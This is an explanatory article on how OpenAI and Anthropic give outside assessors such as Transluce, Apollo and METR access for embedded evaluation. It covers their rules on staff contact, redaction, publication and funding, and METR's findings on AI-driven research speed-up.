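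Transluce's assessors work on site, using devices and a workspace that OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each assessor after screening them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Companies have reason to be careful about giving outsiders access. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

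### Conversations, disputes and publication

The rules on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, team members have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

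Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer at Larch tells an assessor that executives ignored an email about poor monitoring. Without access to internal messages, the assessor would struggle to prove this independently, so whether it could publish the claim would depend largely on Larch confirming an embarrassing story about its own executives.

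The engineer may not say anything at all. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal had left their former colleagues afraid to work with outsiders as before. OpenAI responded to the wider criticism by saying that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

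If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company, then with executives and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take a complaint directly to the committee.

OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules require disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually makes people wait before moving between an inspector and the company it inspects. The field needs such rules because its experts change employers often. For example, Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo.

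Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo accepts similar requests, but not those made only because a finding is unfavourable. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, assessors also have to give the company time to fix problems before they publish. This delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but is harder to justify for a finding about how managers made a decision.

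Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn of a problem it found in a research prototype like the one in the Hugging Face incident. Transluce will, however, give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings. The committee otherwise relies heavily on briefings from management, and it can stop a release, which Transluce cannot. Giving the findings to the committee may therefore do more for safety than publishing them.

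Transluce and Mowshowitz both say the arrangement gives less access than employees have. Mowshowitz still welcomes it because OpenAI invited credible critics without being forced to. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. None of the four appears to have published findings from the programme by early December.

### Anthropic's assessors and their findings

Anthropic started embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

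A team from METR followed in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have workspace and equipment at Anthropic. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) says that their access is nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

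This is a clear improvement on the previous terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to rely on Anthropic's internal report alone for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the company could have blocked publication. It requested no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but readers had to trust that an unfavourable review would also have been published.

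On November 5, METR published its first high-access findings, which cover how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company crosses a threshold when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2".

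*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below the threshold of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, which is 1.5% below the threshold. That margin is far too small to measure reliably, so the public wording sounded more reassuring than the evidence behind it.

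METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's work that the models had crossed the threshold. She works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Anthropic had told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently.

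METR's access produced information that outsiders could not have got from the public report. The findings led to calls for new regulation but are not known to have delayed a model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of the findings. Anthropic wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. There is a good safety reason for that as well as a commercial one, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether a particular redaction was necessary.

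### Meta's board and the assessors compared

| | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's assessors | Anthropic's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Meta, through a trust | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs | Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR raises donations |
| Who picks the questions? | The board, from appeals and Meta's referrals | OpenAI and each assessor agree on them | Only partly public, but METR has examined Anthropic's Risk Report and research speed |
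| Who can publish over the company's objection? | The board | Apollo and Transluce, subject to redactions | METR, subject to redactions |
| Who can stop a release? | Not the board | Not the assessors, but the SSC can | Not the assessors |

The Oversight Board's members have more job security than any of the assessors. Meta has promised to obey their rulings, but doing so requires little sacrifice. The assessors study far more important questions, and the companies they assess can ignore their findings.

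### Depending on access

An assessor who publishes a harsh report may not be given access again. Suppose an assessor at Larch expects a 90% chance of renewed access after a mild report and 60% after a harsh one. If the contract is worth $10 million, the harsh report costs the assessor $3 million on average. A nonprofit that takes no fee could also soften its wording, because losing access would leave the public without an inspector. Its motive would be unselfish, but the report could still mislead people.

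Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the sensible standard that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't fit this standard neatly, because it is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, since even $1 billion over five years would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But it might be less willing to damage a product that its own consultants use and recommend.

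METR does not need fees from AI companies because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. SecureBio, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, accepts payment for some assessments, but the payment never depends on the results, and SecureBio discloses its funding in every public report. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding to paying evaluators itself, but no such system exists yet.

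Another safeguard is the assessor's right to explain publicly how the terms limited its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its agreement. This gives a company a reason not to hide something, provided that journalists, regulators or customers react when an assessor reports a refusal.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge whether they did a good job. A company would then gain less from hiring a friendly evaluator. She thinks METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this ideal, but the redacted Anthropic assessment was much further from it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter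 as well as access.

Independent evidence has an effect only if someone acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation programmes "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says it has not intended to claim that it provides meaningful oversight.

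A law could give assessors a right to enter that does not depend on the company's goodwill. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and a bank can't remove them for writing a critical report. Still, a 2009 review led by the finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the New York Fed's supervisors were too deferential to the banks they examined. Assessors with a permanent right of entry would not have to fear losing access, but working every day among the people they assess could still make them deferential.
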